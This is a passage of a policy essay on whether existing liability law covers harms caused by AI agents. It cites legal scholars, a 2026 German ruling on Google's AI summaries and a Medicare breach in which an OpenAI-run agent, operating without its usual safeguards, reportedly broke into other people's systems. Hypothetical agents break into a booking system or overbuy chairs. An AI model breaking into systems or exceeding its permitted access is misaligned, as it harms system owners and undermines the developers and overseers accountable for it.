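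The best reply to Rossini is that courts have dealt with similar problems before. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than most people assume. His argument does not depend on agents being predictable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) starts from the premise that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what AI systems will do. A carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes even though it can't anticipate which driver will crash because of them. The brake supplier may be liable too, and the developer of a model used in another company's agent is in a roughly similar position.

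A German court gave this view some support in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users can check the answers themselves. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. However, Google published those summaries itself, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a developer supplies a model and another company decides how to use it.

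Herbosch's reply is strongest for behaviour that no customer would want, such as breaking into a booking system. A court could call a model defective for that without working out how it reached the decision. The reply is weaker where the agent only makes a poor decision. If a purchasing agent buys 400 chairs when a careful employee would have bought 300, it is hard to say whether the model was defective, the instructions were vague or the buyer expected too much.

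In the Medicare breach, a law about products sold to the public may not apply, because OpenAI was running the agent internally. Services Australia would have a reasonable case that OpenAI was negligent, because OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards and with a route to other people's systems. But the agency's losses would be mainly staff time and repairs, and paying for a few weeks of investigation would not deter a company of OpenAI's size.

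Ramakrishnan (2026) makes a more basic objection to relying on lawsuits. Society depends heavily on the developers of advanced AI to discover and understand its risks, and liability after the event can be inadequate and in some respects perverse. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to check beforehand that developers are investigating risks properly. The Medicare case largely supports this argument. Services Australia apparently didn't know about the breach until OpenAI told it, so a less diligent company could have avoided a claim by never searching its records.

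Still, Rossini's gap seems narrower than it first appears. Courts can probably hold a developer liable under existing law when its model breaks into a system, if someone discovers the break-in and can prove which model did it. Cases are harder when the losses are small and the developer controls the evidence. A lawsuit can also help identify the responsible person. In an American case, the claimant's lawyers can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath, even if only the company will pay. They could ask who let the agent run without its usual safeguards, although many companies would settle before anyone had to answer.
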